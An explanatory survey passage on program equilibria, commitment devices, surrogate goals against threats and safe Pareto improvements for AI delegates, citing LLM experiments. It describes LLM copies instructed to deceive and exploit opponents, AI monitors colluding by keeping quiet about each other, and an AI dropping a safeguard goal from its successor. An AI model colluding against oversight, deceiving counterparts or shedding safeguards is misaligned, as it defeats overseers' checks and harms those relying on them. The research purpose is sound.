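| **Always defects** | 5% | 1.20 |

With these payoffs, no program can average more than 3 as long as the chance of outright cooperation is at most one third. If the chance is higher, an opponent would gain by defecting some of the time. The result also assumes that a program can't detect whether it is being simulated. A program that could detect this would cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

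Simulation becomes harder with three players. If each program runs both of the others, every run starts 1.9 new ones on average, and the total can grow without limit. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) avoids this by having each program draw the number of steps in advance and pass a smaller number to the programs it simulates. This works best if all the programs share a source of random numbers. Without one, simulation can't support every agreement that the identity test can.

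A program can also base its choice on a proof about the other program. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) analyses a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem, by which a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". The system can prove from the code that if this statement is provable, both programs will find the proof and cooperate. The statement is therefore provable, so they do cooperate. Andrew Critch later showed that this still works when the programs search only for proofs up to a certain length.

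By the same logic, two programs will both defect if each is written to defect when it can prove that the other defects, and to cooperate otherwise. It is also hard to prove how a large neural network will act, whereas a program can simulate one without analyzing how it works.

Some programs can cooperate even when their programmers chose different methods. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proved that his simulating program and several proof-based ones cooperate with each other. The identity test does not cooperate with any of them.

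### Unequal deals are stable too

The identity test can enforce many outcomes besides equal cooperation. Suppose both players submit the same program, which defects unless the other program is identical. If the programs are identical, Column always cooperates and Row cooperates 60 per cent of the time. Column would like a better deal, but if it submitted any other program, Row's program would defect and Column would get a payoff of at most 1.

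| How often Row cooperates | Row's average | Column's average |
|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| **60%** | 3.80 | 1.80 |
| **34%** | 4.32 | 1.02 |

Every row of the table is a program equilibrium. In the last one, the player Row gets almost exactly the most that Press and Dyson's extortioner could get, without needing a long series of rounds to teach Column to comply.

Kalai and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, the commitment folk theorem. For any two-player game with finitely many actions, they construct a set of commitment devices that can support any average payoffs the players could reach together. The only condition is that each player gets at least its guaranteed minimum, the most it could secure against an opponent trying to hold its payoff down. Either player may decline to commit, but the other player can still punish it.

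Tennenholtz had proved a similar theorem for programs that randomise separately. Kalai and colleagues add a shared lottery, which helps in games where someone has to give way. In one example, two players who fight get 2 each. If only one gives way, that player gets 0 and the other gets 10, and if both give way, both get 0. When the players randomise separately, they can average at most 3.125 each, but a shared coin toss to decide who gives way raises this to 5. The players can hold such a lottery without an outsider. Each submits a plan and a random number between 0 and 1. If the plans match, the devices add the two numbers, drop any whole-number part, and use the result to pick the outcome, so neither player can bias the draw alone. If the plans differ, each device punishes the other player.

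The guaranteed minimum can be very low when one side can do harm. The earlier threatener can inflict damage of 5 but loses 1 by doing so. The target's guaranteed minimum is therefore −5, and any payment from 0 to 5 can occur in equilibrium. For example, both sides could submit a program under which the target pays 4.90 and the threatener does no harm. If the programs don't match, the target refuses to pay and the threatener inflicts the damage. Neither side gains by changing its program.

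The players still have to settle on one of these many equilibria. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a buyer and a seller in an office full of contracts, where a sale takes effect only if both sign the same one. They think talking beforehand makes agreement fairly likely. But if two companies each submit a program that demands 60 per cent of a resource and punishes anything else, reading the code only confirms that the demands clash. Some programs can renegotiate after such a clash, but the theorem gives no reason to expect a fair deal rather than an unfair one.

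### What inspection requires in practice

A player can rely on another program only if it can see the program's code, predict what the code will do, and know that this code is the one running. AI agents in 2025 and 2026 only partly meet these conditions.

Developers have published the weights of some models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, but keep others secret, often for good reasons. Oesterheld points out that trading firms compete over a fixed sum and don't want rivals to know how their programs work. Auctioneers do publish their rules, but bidders don't reveal their strategies in return. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) describes partial access as the normal situation. An agent may be able to question another model without seeing its weights, or may know only that they both belong to the same model family.

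To make predictions about short programs reliable, Duclaux and colleagues wrote a theory of proof-based programs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Nobody can yet do this for the full behaviour of a large language model.

Trusted hardware can show which program is running, and it is now practical for large models. Schlegel and Sun report that NVIDIA's Hopper chips can run language models in sealed mode with at most a 7 per cent loss in performance, and they cite work from 2025 on running autonomous agents this way. This hardware suits the identity test because two agents can compare fingerprints of their code without revealing the code. It also shares the test's weakness, since any update changes the fingerprint.

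Sealed hardware might make owners more willing to allow inspection. Schlegel and Sun describe one-time programs, which run once and then provably delete their secrets. Two companies could load their agents into such a system, let each examine the other, and know that neither would keep a copy of the other. The agents would still need to finish the inspection before either made a binding commitment.

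The smart contracts described earlier meet all three conditions, but only for simple tasks such as payments.

### Agents that learn to commit

The programs described so far follow rules that a person wrote. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) instead trained agents to work out what to promise. These agents don't read each other's code. Each turn has three stages.

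1. Each agent announces the action it proposes to take.
2. Each agent sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit to the joint plan.
3. If every agent commits, the environment makes them carry out the plan. If any agent declines, all of them act freely.

Unlike the naive learners described earlier, Zhu and colleagues' agents estimate how their own proposals affect the others' willingness to commit. In the prisoner's dilemma, averaged over ten training runs, they learned to propose cooperation and commit to it. When there was no joint commitment, they defected. Agents trained separately by a standard method ended up defecting against each other, as did agents that could offer each other payments. A mediator that tried to maximise the total payoff came second.

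In another game, one agent could give up 1 each round so that the other gained 2. Neither had a reason to do so in a single round, but when agents could commit to several rounds at once, they learned to take turns, which gives each an average of 0.5 a round instead of 0. In a game about contributing to a common fund, groups of 2, 3, 5 and 10 agents agreed on a plan more than 99 per cent of the time.

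The common-fund result relied on a training penalty for proposals that left any agent worse off than it would be without a deal. Self-interested companies might not train their agents that way. The environment also enforced every agreement perfectly, so the experiments show that agents can learn to use a commitment device but not that they could build one. The protocol has an advantage over Kalai and colleagues' devices because it does not bind the other agents to punish one that refuses, so nobody can use it to make a threat credible.

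### Language models that read each other's code

Language models may be able to judge code that is too complicated for a formal proof. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them as approximate interpreters, so that an agent responds to the apparent meaning of its opponent's program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this ability in 12 models. Each model was shown the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

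The best model, o4-mini, predicted correctly 88 per cent of the time when the researchers had removed comments and replaced the strategies' names. When they also scrambled every other name in the code, its accuracy fell only to 84 per cent. Reasoning in steps raised Mistral Small's accuracy on the original code from 40 to 80 per cent. Strategies that used chance were harder to predict.

Accuracy of 88 per cent could be enough to support cooperation. Suppose two players each submit a program that cooperates if it judges the other to be a conditional cooperator, and each judgement is independently right 88 per cent of the time. Both then average 2.87. A player who switched to a program that always defects would fool the other only 12 per cent of the time and average 1.48. But a player who wanted to exploit the other would write a program to mislead the one reading it, and the 239 strategies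 weren't written to do that.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's next experiment allowed such deception. Copies of Kimi K2 wrote programs to play either the repeated prisoner's dilemma or a coin-collecting game on a grid. Each match had ten stages, and before each new stage a model could read its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own. The researchers told some copies simply to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it helped. They ran every pairing ten times.

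The deceptive copies tried hardest to exploit their opponents but didn't score much higher than they did. All three types generally did best against the cooperative copies, which lost only a moderate amount to exploitation. Programs relied on reading the opponent's code most in the first stage. Later programs mostly responded to the opponent's moves, and in the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler, often resembling tit-for-tat. Much of the cooperation may therefore have come from repeated play rather than from programs reading each other's code.

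The researchers then used the scores to simulate a population in which successful types spread. In the coin game, the plain payoff maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperators was stable, but so was a population of deceivers. All the players were copies of one model, whose training data probably included material about tit-for-tat, so the results may not hold for different models in unfamiliar games.

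Cooperation between AI agents isn't always good for the people who rely on them. Some safety methods use one model to check or argue against another, and they fail if the two cover for each other. Duclaux and colleagues model this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent is tempted to report the other, and cooperation means that both keep quiet. When each program could learn more about its opponent, more cooperation was possible in equilibrium, and cooperation was more likely to spread in a simulated population. A developer who wants agents to check each other honestly may therefore need to limit what they can learn about each other, even though the same information would help them keep agreements in other settings.

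## Surrogate goals and their test in language models

Even when a threatener and a target can read each other's code, they may misjudge each other, so that the target refuses, the threatener carries out the threat, and both lose. A surrogate goal would make that outcome harmless to the target's principal. The principal gives the target, its delegate, an extra goal, such as preventing an odd but harmless event, and the target takes threats to cause that event as seriously as threats to do real damage.

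According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017) gave the first public account and introduced the term. In its example, Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, and Bob threatens to kill her unless she pays. Alice changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead, and if Alice refuses to pay and he carries out that threat, nobody dies. Baumann had advanced AI systems in mind and doubted that people could change their values like this.

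Yudkowsky reached a similar idea independently while considering a different kind of accident. Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* describes an AI system with an exact description of human values. A single flipped bit could reverse its goals, making it seek the worst outcome instead of the best. As a safeguard, its designers might add to the description that the worst possible event is a particular string of characters appearing on a piece of paper. A system with reversed goals would then fill the universe with such paper, which would kill everyone but spare them anything worse than death. An extortionist would also threaten to produce the paper.

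Yudkowsky rejected this safeguard. He argued that the system would realise that the paper is a danger only because the system cares about it, and would leave that goal out of any successor it built. Baumann replies that the system could also care about keeping its goals as they are, though he admits that a blanket ban on changes might block useful ones. An updateless agent wouldn't need to change its goals, because it would take threats against the surrogate seriously if that were the best policy.

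### What the principal saves

Suppose a threatener demands 30, and the delegate concedes with probability 0.6. The delegate may refuse to discourage threats, as under Yudkowsky's rule for unfair offers, or because it doubts the threatener is serious. Whenever it refuses, the threatener carries out the threat, and the principal loses 100 and the threatener 20. The table compares this with a threat against a surrogate, where the threatener also loses 20 by carrying out the threat.

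| | Threat against the original goal | Threat against the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| **Principal's average loss from concessions** | 0.6 × 30 = 18 | 18 |
| **Principal's average loss from executed threats** | 0.4 × 100 = 40 | 0 |
| **Principal's total loss** | 58 | 18 |
| **Threatener's average gain** | 18 − 0.4 × 20 = 10 | 10 |

The principal still loses 18 to extortion, so a surrogate goal doesn't replace other defences. But unlike a policy of refusing threats, it costs the threatener nothing, so the threatener has no reason to punish the target for adopting it. Threateners might punish a refuser to discourage others, and they would aim at what the refuser really values. Baumann therefore suggests adopting a surrogate goal before any tougher policy, so that any punishment for that policy also falls on the surrogate.

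Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), who tested the idea in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, mention another advantage. To pay the threatener to go away, a principal would have to estimate how much the threatener could otherwise extract. With a surrogate goal, the principal only has to make the delegate respond to the new threat as it would have to the old one.

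### Why the threatener must slightly prefer the surrogate

In the table, the threatener gains 10 either way, so it might still threaten the original goal. DiGiovanni uses concession equivalence to describe how to make the surrogate threat more attractive. Suppose the threatener would lose α times as much by carrying out a threat against the original goal as by carrying out an equally credible surrogate threat. A target's policy is α-concession-equivalent if, for every demand, the target is equally likely to concede to either threat. When α is 1, the threatener is indifferent. When α is slightly more than 1, the surrogate threat gives the threatener the same chance of a concession with less to lose. For example, if the threatener would lose 19 instead of 20 by carrying out the surrogate threat, α is about 1.05, and the threatener gains 10.4 on average by using it.

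A larger α can compensate a threatener who doubts that the target will respond as promised. Suppose the threatener sees a 10 per cent chance that the surrogate is a trick and the target will ignore threats against it. The chance of a concession then falls from 60 to 54 per cent, and a surrogate threat that costs 20 to carry out would gain the threatener only 7 on average. To make the surrogate as attractive as the original goal, the target would have to take surrogate threats costing about 13.5 as seriously as original threats costing 20, which makes α about 1.5.

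The target could instead concede less often to threats against the original goal. If it conceded to them 55 per cent of the time, the threatener would gain only 7.5 from them, compared with 10 from threats against the surrogate. But if a threatener overlooked the surrogate, the principal would then lose 61.5 on average instead of 58. Oesterheld and colleagues chose to leave responses to ordinary threats unchanged, partly for this reason.

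Concession equivalence describes behaviour, so the delegate doesn't have to care about the surrogate in any deeper sense. A company can write a rule for how its AI agent responds to one kind of threat without changing the agent's other goals.

### Choosing a surrogate

A delegate that really cares about its surrogate might waste resources on it when nobody is making a threat. Baumann chose a precisely sized platinum sphere because such spheres almost never occur by chance. He thinks a dormant goal would be better, meaning that the agent cares about the sphere only when somebody creates it to carry out a threat. The agent then has to distinguish threats from ordinary trade, which is difficult.

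The threatener shouldn't be able to threaten both goals at once. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murders in general, a threat to kill her would also threaten that goal. Bob might also threaten her life and the sphere together to put more pressure on her. Baumann suggests making the harm grow with the size of the sphere, so that a threatener who wants more pressure can threaten a bigger sphere instead.

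The hardest requirement is that the surrogate make threats neither more nor less attractive than before, which Baumann calls threatener-neutrality. A platinum sphere may not meet it, because platinum may become cheaper and because a death threat is illegal while making a sphere isn't. Baumann suggests a rule that picks a surrogate for the circumstances so that the costs of the two threats rise and fall together. A threat by the threatener to burn its own money fits this rule well, because the target can require the sum to match what the original threat would have cost.

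Choosing a surrogate is harder when other people are involved. A threat to kill Alice also puts pressure on her relatives, but if each relative has a different surrogate, a threat involving the sphere puts pressure only on Alice. Bob may then prefer the death threat. If unrelated people all choose the same surrogate, each may pay to stop threats meant for somebody else. Baumann proposes that people choose surrogates that overlap exactly as much as their original goals do, but he doesn't know how they could agree to do this.

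### A test with threats to burn money

Oesterheld and colleagues tried to make language models respond to threats of burning money as they would to ordinary threats. GPT-4 drafted 101 scenarios. People then reviewed the scenarios twice and corrected most of them. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. Each scenario has three versions.

- **Original threat.** The company will spend a stated sum on spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant.
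- **Surrogate threat.** The company will burn the same sum of its own money.
- **Pointless threat.** The threatener will spend the sum on something that neither side cares about, such as baking pineapple pizzas.

The third version tests whether a model has learned to give in to anything that sounds like a threat. Before training, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to the original ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that the models had rarely read about pointless threats, since people who make threats usually have a reason to expect them to work. Other models seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made the test trivial because they would have treated all threats alike. The researchers therefore told the models to ignore ineffective threats and give in to highly effective ones, so the models' starting behaviour in the experiment is partly a product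 of these instructions.

The simplest way to add the surrogate goal was to explain the idea in a prompt, with instructions to treat the two kinds of threat identically and examples of each. The researchers also tried fine-tuning, or further training on examples. They collected a model's answers to original threats and trained it to give the same answers to the matching surrogate threats. They also trained it to keep its answers to original threats and to refuse pointless threats. Each run used 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing.

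The last method, called scaffolding, used ordinary code to divide the work into three steps.

1. The model decides whether the text contains a threat by somebody to burn their own money.
2. If it does, the model rewrites the text in a new conversation, replacing that threat with the one the threatener would otherwise have made.
3. In another new conversation, the model decides how to respond to the rewritten text.

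The model that makes the final decision never receives the surrogate threat or any mention of surrogate goals. If it did, it might infer that burning money can't hurt its user and refuse more often. When the first two steps work perfectly, the response is guaranteed to match. The researchers also tried fine-tuning the model that does the rewriting.

To measure success, Oesterheld and colleagues sampled 20 responses to each threat. For each scenario, they compared the model's probability of giving in to the original threat before the change with its probability of giving in to the surrogate threat afterwards. They squared the differences and averaged them over the scenarios. Squaring keeps errors from cancelling out when a model gives in too often in some scenarios and too rarely in others.

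Chance alone would make this measure too high. Suppose a model gives in to each threat half the time. In two sets of 20 responses, one for each threat, the share of concessions will usually differ a little, and the squared difference will average 0.025, as if the true probabilities were 16 percentage points apart. The researchers therefore subtracted an estimate of this noise, so the corrected figure can be slightly negative when the two behaviours are very close.

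### What worked

Fine-tuning matched the original responses most closely, the three-step method was nearly as close, and the simple prompt did much worse. Neither fine-tuning nor the three-step method detectably changed how models responded to original threats, and models generally handled pointless threats well under both. The simple prompt did poorly on original threats and gave inconsistent results on pointless ones.

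The comparison between the two best methods is weaker than this ranking suggests. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, which often refused to rewrite threats in the second step of scaffolding. Its refusals left only 55 of the 101 scenarios for judging the three-step method on GPT-3.5. The method's good results therefore come mainly from other models, which the researchers did not fine-tune.

A separate set of 1,216 scenarios tested whether models would start protecting money from fire when nobody had made a threat. An agent with a badly designed surrogate goal might campaign against an art installation that burns banknotes. Some scenarios used the word "threat" in another sense, as when a bush fire threatens a house full of cash. The next table shows roughly how far each method moved the probability that a model would act to save the money. "Reasoning" means the model wrote out its reasoning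 before answering.

| Method | Change in behaviour when nobody makes a threat |
|---|---|
| **Three steps** | At most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |
| **Simple prompt, with reasoning** | A little over 5 points |
| **Fine-tuning** | About 9 points |
| **Simple prompt, without reasoning** | More than 10 points |

The three-step method has few side effects because it changes only texts that contain a surrogate threat. It had little or no effect on scores in standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. With the simple prompt, Claude 3 Opus did much worse on such tests, apparently because it refused more questions, while GPT-4's scores stayed about the same. But GPT-4 became far more likely to refuse when the researchers asked whether it agreed with various statements about its goals and character.

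The results appeared in April 2026, but the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions tested date from November 2023 and Claude 3 Opus dates from 2024. Newer models might follow the simple prompt much better, since doing so mostly requires applying a complicated instruction consistently. They might also refuse threats more often by default, which would make a matching response easier to produce but weaker evidence about the method.

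In every scenario the model could only give in or refuse. A real company could also answer hostile advertisements with its own, and it's unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. The rewriting step is also harder outside the laboratory. The scenarios included a known original threat, but a real threatener who offers to burn $100,000 may never have said how it would otherwise have used the money.

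No scenario included a threatener that could choose what to threaten. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can make a model respond as intended to threats against the surrogate, but not that anyone would switch to making those threats. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

### Whether a threatener would believe it

Once a surrogate threat arrives, the principal loses 30 if the delegate concedes and nothing if it refuses. A principal who can still give the delegate orders will therefore tell it to refuse. A 10 per cent chance of such an order discourages the threatener as much as the 10 per cent chance of a trick did earlier. A surrogate goal works only as a policy that is hard to modify, even though it is meant to protect the party that adopts it.

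In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018), Baumann argues that a surrogate goal is also hard for outsiders to detect. People usually learn what others value by watching what they do. Someone who keeps avoiding danger, for example, evidently wants to live. But an agent with a well-designed surrogate goal devotes no resources to it until a threat arrives, so outsiders see good evidence of the original goal and none of the surrogate. The agent could prove that it cares about the surrogate by devoting resources to it, but this would be wasteful. Baumann would prefer AI systems whose goals anyone can inspect.

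The three-step method has an advantage over fine-tuning here, because a threatener could read its code and instructions as well as test a copy by sending it surrogate threats. With a fine-tuned model, the threatener could only run the tests.

A threatener that doesn't believe the target has a surrogate goal will threaten the original goal, as it would have done anyway. Baumann points out that this leaves the target no worse off, provided it still responds to such threats as it used to.

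### Threateners who know their own costs

A threatener may believe in the surrogate and still ignore it, for reasons the target can't see. It may be able to hire thugs cheaply, or fear that burning money would make it look ridiculous. Baumann's *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models a threatener who privately knows how much it would lose by carrying out each threat and chooses the one with the smaller loss. The target can draw more threats to the surrogate by reducing the average loss from carrying out surrogate threats, but this strengthens the threatener's position and lets it demand more.

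The table applies the model to the earlier example, in which the principal loses 40 on average when a threat is executed. It assumes that the loss from each threat varies independently around its average with a standard deviation of 5, and that the threatener can raise its demand by half of whatever it saves.

| Average discount on the surrogate threat | Threats that target the surrogate | Harm avoided | Extra paid in concessions | Net benefit |
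|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 50% | 20.0 | 1.4 | 18.6 |
| **5** | 76% | 30.4 | 3.0 | 27.4 |
| **10** | 92% | 36.9 | 5.1 | 31.7 |
| **15** | 98% | 39.3 | 7.5 | 31.8 |
| **20** | Nearly 100% | 39.9 | 10.0 | 29.9 |

The best discount is about 12, which still leaves one in 25 threats aimed at the original goal. With less at stake, a surrogate goal might not be worth adopting. The trade-off is milder if the two costs rise and fall together, so burned money should need a smaller discount if the amount tracks the cost of the original threat.

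The threatener may also be unsure how much the target cares about the surrogate. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, shows that the surrogate may then have to look much more vulnerable than the original goal. Suppose a threatener expects to gain 1 − 1/*x* from threatening a goal with vulnerability *x*. This describes someone who mainly wants to avoid threatening a target that doesn't care. If the original goal has a vulnerability of exactly 10, threatening it is worth 0.9. If the surrogate's vulnerability is equally likely to be 6 or some higher number, the threatener will prefer the surrogate only if the higher number is more than 30, which brings the average above 18. Baumann doesn't claim that real threateners have preferences like these, and some might prefer to gamble on a surrogate that could turn out to be very vulnerable.

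### More threats at a lower price

Threats that cost less to carry out may also attract people who would otherwise make none. Suppose carrying out a threat against the original goal would cost one threatener 50. With the earlier numbers, making that threat would lose them 2 on average, so they leave the target alone. If carrying out a surrogate threat costs them only 40, they gain 2 on average by making one, and the principal loses 18 instead of nothing.

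The principal would end up worse off overall only if such cases were common enough to more than triple the number of threats, because it loses 58 per threat without the surrogate and 18 with it. That could happen if the surrogate removed a moral or legal barrier, since many people who would never arrange a killing might be willing to burn some money. A target can limit the problem by taking a surrogate threat seriously only if the threatener could have carried out the original one, and only if carrying out either would be about equally bad for the threatener, counting the risk of prison. An AI agent would have to estimate how bad each would be for every threatener it met.

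### A reason to build tougher delegates

Vojtěch Kovařík, a researcher in game theory and AI safety, has formalised the more basic objection that people who know a surrogate will absorb the damage have a reason to bargain harder. In his example, bandits demand a share of a caravan's goods. The merchant's guards treat an unarmed demand as seriously as an armed one, so the bandits can leave their weapons at home. The merchant's payoff is listed first.

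| | Bandits come armed | Bandits come unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Guards give in** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| **Guards resist** | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

If the guards keep giving in, both sides gain 1 from the change. But the merchant chooses the guards' orders, and earns 9 instead of 4 by having them resist unarmed bandits. Against guards who resist, the bandits still lose less by coming unarmed. In the only equilibrium, therefore, the guards resist and the bandits come unarmed, which leaves the bandits with −1 instead of the 3 they got before.

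Bandits who foresee this and can commit first will insist on coming armed. The guards then give in and both sides get 3, as they would without the surrogate. If each side believes that it has committed first, armed bandits meet guards who resist, and the surrogate has helped to cause the violence it was supposed to prevent. This can happen without the merchant planning it, because if merchants with tougher guards earn more, others will copy them.

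The same payoffs could describe rangers who keep the forest safe and charge for it, so an outcome that makes the bandits lose out may not be good in general. In Kovařík's version of the ranger case, the rangers leave because they expect the merchant not to pay, and the merchant ends up with 0 instead of 3.

In the discussion that followed, one reader proposed a stronger commitment. The merchant would work out how often the guards should resist if all bandits were armed, and then keep to that rate with unarmed ones. Bandits would come unarmed only to merchants who had made this commitment. Kovařík agreed that this would solve the problem but couldn't see how people would do it, since nobody can easily tell what orders a merchant would have given in a world without surrogates. He thought it might be more realistic for very powerful AI systems. He tentatively concluded that surrogate goals would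 help in some situations and fail in others.

Oesterheld replied that he already knew of the problem and considered it manageable in many cases. If an agent changes its own goals immediately, it will care about the surrogate in every later decision, including how tough to be. Two people in a dispute could get a similar effect by paying their lawyers as if the surrogate harm were real. A lawyer paid this way would ignore her client's pleas never to give in, though the client might still have picked an unusually aggressive lawyer. The order of decisions therefore matters, and DiGiovanni notes that surrogate goals arguably work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments.

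This reply doesn't cover the three-step method, because the model that makes the final decision has no surrogate goal. It follows the instructions its owner has written for ordinary threats, and the owner can make those instructions tougher. But the same instructions also apply to threats against the original goal, which restrains the owner. In the earlier example, cutting the chance of conceding from 60 to 30 per cent leaves the owner better off by 9 on each surrogate threat but worse off by 21 on each original one. The owner therefore loses on average by being tougher as long as more than 30 per cent of threats still target the original goal. This restraint weakens as the surrogate draws more threats away from the original goal.

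## Safe Pareto improvements in bargaining between delegates

A surrogate goal makes a failed negotiation less harmful while leaving each side's demands unchanged. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a wider class of changes with this property. The paper calls a change a Pareto improvement if it leaves nobody worse off, and safe if this holds however the delegates would have bargained. Principals can therefore agree to a safe Pareto improvement without estimating how likely conflict is or who would win.

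### The Demand Game

Two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to claim the desert and whether to raise an army. Aliceland's choices are in the rows, and its payoff comes first.

| | Claim with army | Refrain with army | Claim without army | Refrain without army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim with army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
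| **Refrain with army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Claim without army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain without army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so each commission is better off choosing an army whatever the other chooses. That leaves the four outcomes in the top left corner, where both countries have armies, and these resemble Chicken. If both countries claim the desert, they fight a devastating war. Even brilliant strategists may fail to avoid it, because the payoffs don't determine which country should give way.

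The parliaments don't know what their commissions will do, but they can change the commissions' instructions. Each publicly tells its commission to raise no army and to treat two rival claims as if they were as bad as war. A parliament could do this by tying the commissioners' pay to the following table.

| | Bobbesia claims | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland claims** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
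| **Aliceland refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

These payoffs match the top left corner of the original game, so the commissions should make the same choices as before. But the countries get a different outcome, because two unarmed claims don't really lead to war.

| Who claims the desert | Countries' payoffs under the old instructions | Countries' payoffs under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| **Both** | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
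| **Only Aliceland** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Only Bobbesia** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Neither** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The new instructions help both countries if there would have been a war, and otherwise change nothing. If each commission claims the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's random equilibrium, war breaks out one time in 16. The new instructions then raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The parliaments don't need this estimate to agree, because even a parliament that expects to win the desert loses nothing by agreeing.

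The invented penalty for rival claims is essential. Suppose the parliaments banned armies but let the commissions follow the countries' true payoffs. Each commission would do better by claiming the desert whatever the other did, so both would claim it and each country would get 1. A country that would otherwise have won the desert and got 2 would be worse off.

Neither country can safely disarm alone, so each parliament tells its commission to follow the new table only if the other parliament has given matching instructions, and otherwise to claim the desert with an army. Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma has the same form. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that principals can support any safe Pareto improvement (SPI) in this way, as a program equilibrium, if the original instructions would give each of them at least its guaranteed minimum. In the Demand Game that minimum is 0,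 which a country can get by refraining with an army when the other claims.

### What the delegates have to be like

Write Π(*G*) for the outcome that the delegates would reach in a game *G*. The principals don't know this outcome, so Oesterheld and Conitzer treat it as random. A changed game *G*′ is an SPI on *G* if

*u*(Π(*G*′)) ≥ *u*(Π(*G*)) with certainty,

where *u* gives the principals' true payoffs and the inequality has to hold for each principal. To prove that a change meets this condition, Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions.

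1. Delegates never choose an option that does worse than some other option whatever the opponent does. Removing such options doesn't affect how they play.
2. Once those options are gone, delegates play games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure if relabelling the options, and rescaling or shifting each player's payoffs, turns one into the other.

Their main theorem gives the principals a way to check whether a changed game meets the definition of an SPI. It does exactly when the principals can match each outcome of the original game with the outcomes that might replace it, and every replacement is at least as good for every principal as the original outcome. The last table above shows this matching for the Demand Game.

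The assumptions are much weaker than a prediction of who will give way, but they can fail. Delegates may choose options that look bad in a single round if they play repeatedly, as people do when they cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, or if they can make further commitments of their own. They may also respond to labels. For example, a delegate might back down from an army but not from a visiting head of government, even if its payoffs are the same in both cases. Language models may be especially prone to this, since several of the models that Kundu and colleagues tested reacted to details of wording.

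Insisting on safety can also rule out an attractive deal. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's games, no SPI helps. The delegates might be equally likely to end with payoffs of 4 and 0 or of 0 and 4, so each principal averages 2. A different outcome would give both principals 3. Principals who trusted these odds would choose it, but it isn't an SPI, because whoever would have got 4 loses 1.

Finding an SPI can also be hard. Deciding whether one exists under the two assumptions is NP-complete, even with two players, so no known method solves every large case quickly. A computer has to map the game the delegates would play into the full game so that every outcome corresponds to one at least as good. This resembles searching for a small network inside a larger one, and it is manageable if the delegates have only a few sensible options.

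The problem becomes easy if the principals can invent new options for their delegates and decide what each combination will lead to. They might say, "Play as if you could go to war, but if you both claim the desert, draw lots for a peaceful outcome." They then only need to check whether the delegates might reach an outcome that is worse for one principal, and no better for the other, than some mixture of the game's outcomes. A computer can do this in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the game's size.

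### Programs that renegotiate

The parliaments in the Demand Game don't assign probabilities to what their commissions will do. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies players who do have such expectations, possibly mistaken ones, and who each submit the program that looks best to them. The programs can read each other's code. A renegotiation program uses an ordinary program as its default and adds a chance to renegotiate the result.

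1. It checks whether the other program can also renegotiate. If not, it follows its default.
2. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry out the improvement.
4. If the proposals differ, both programs follow their defaults.

In the earlier dispute over a successor's values, one agent demands 50 per cent of the influence and the other demands 80 per cent, with a doomsday device to punish refusal. In DiGiovanni's account of how renegotiation programs would change this, both agents keep their demands, but each adds a proposal that, if the demands clash, both will try to take over without using doomsday devices. The demands still add up to 130 per cent, so the agents still fight, but neither sets off the device.

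The replacement can also be peaceful. Two parties heading for war over a territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting it as the war would have. They could also simulate the war and honour the result. In all these cases, the agents only need to agree on a less destructive outcome if bargaining fails. They don't need to agree on a fair division, which the two systems with different bargaining solutions couldn't do.

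Whether a player wants to add renegotiation depends on the program it meets.

| The other program | Effect of adding renegotiation |
|---|---|
| **Can't renegotiate** | None |
| **Proposes a different improvement** | None |
| **Proposes the same improvement** | At least as good for both players |

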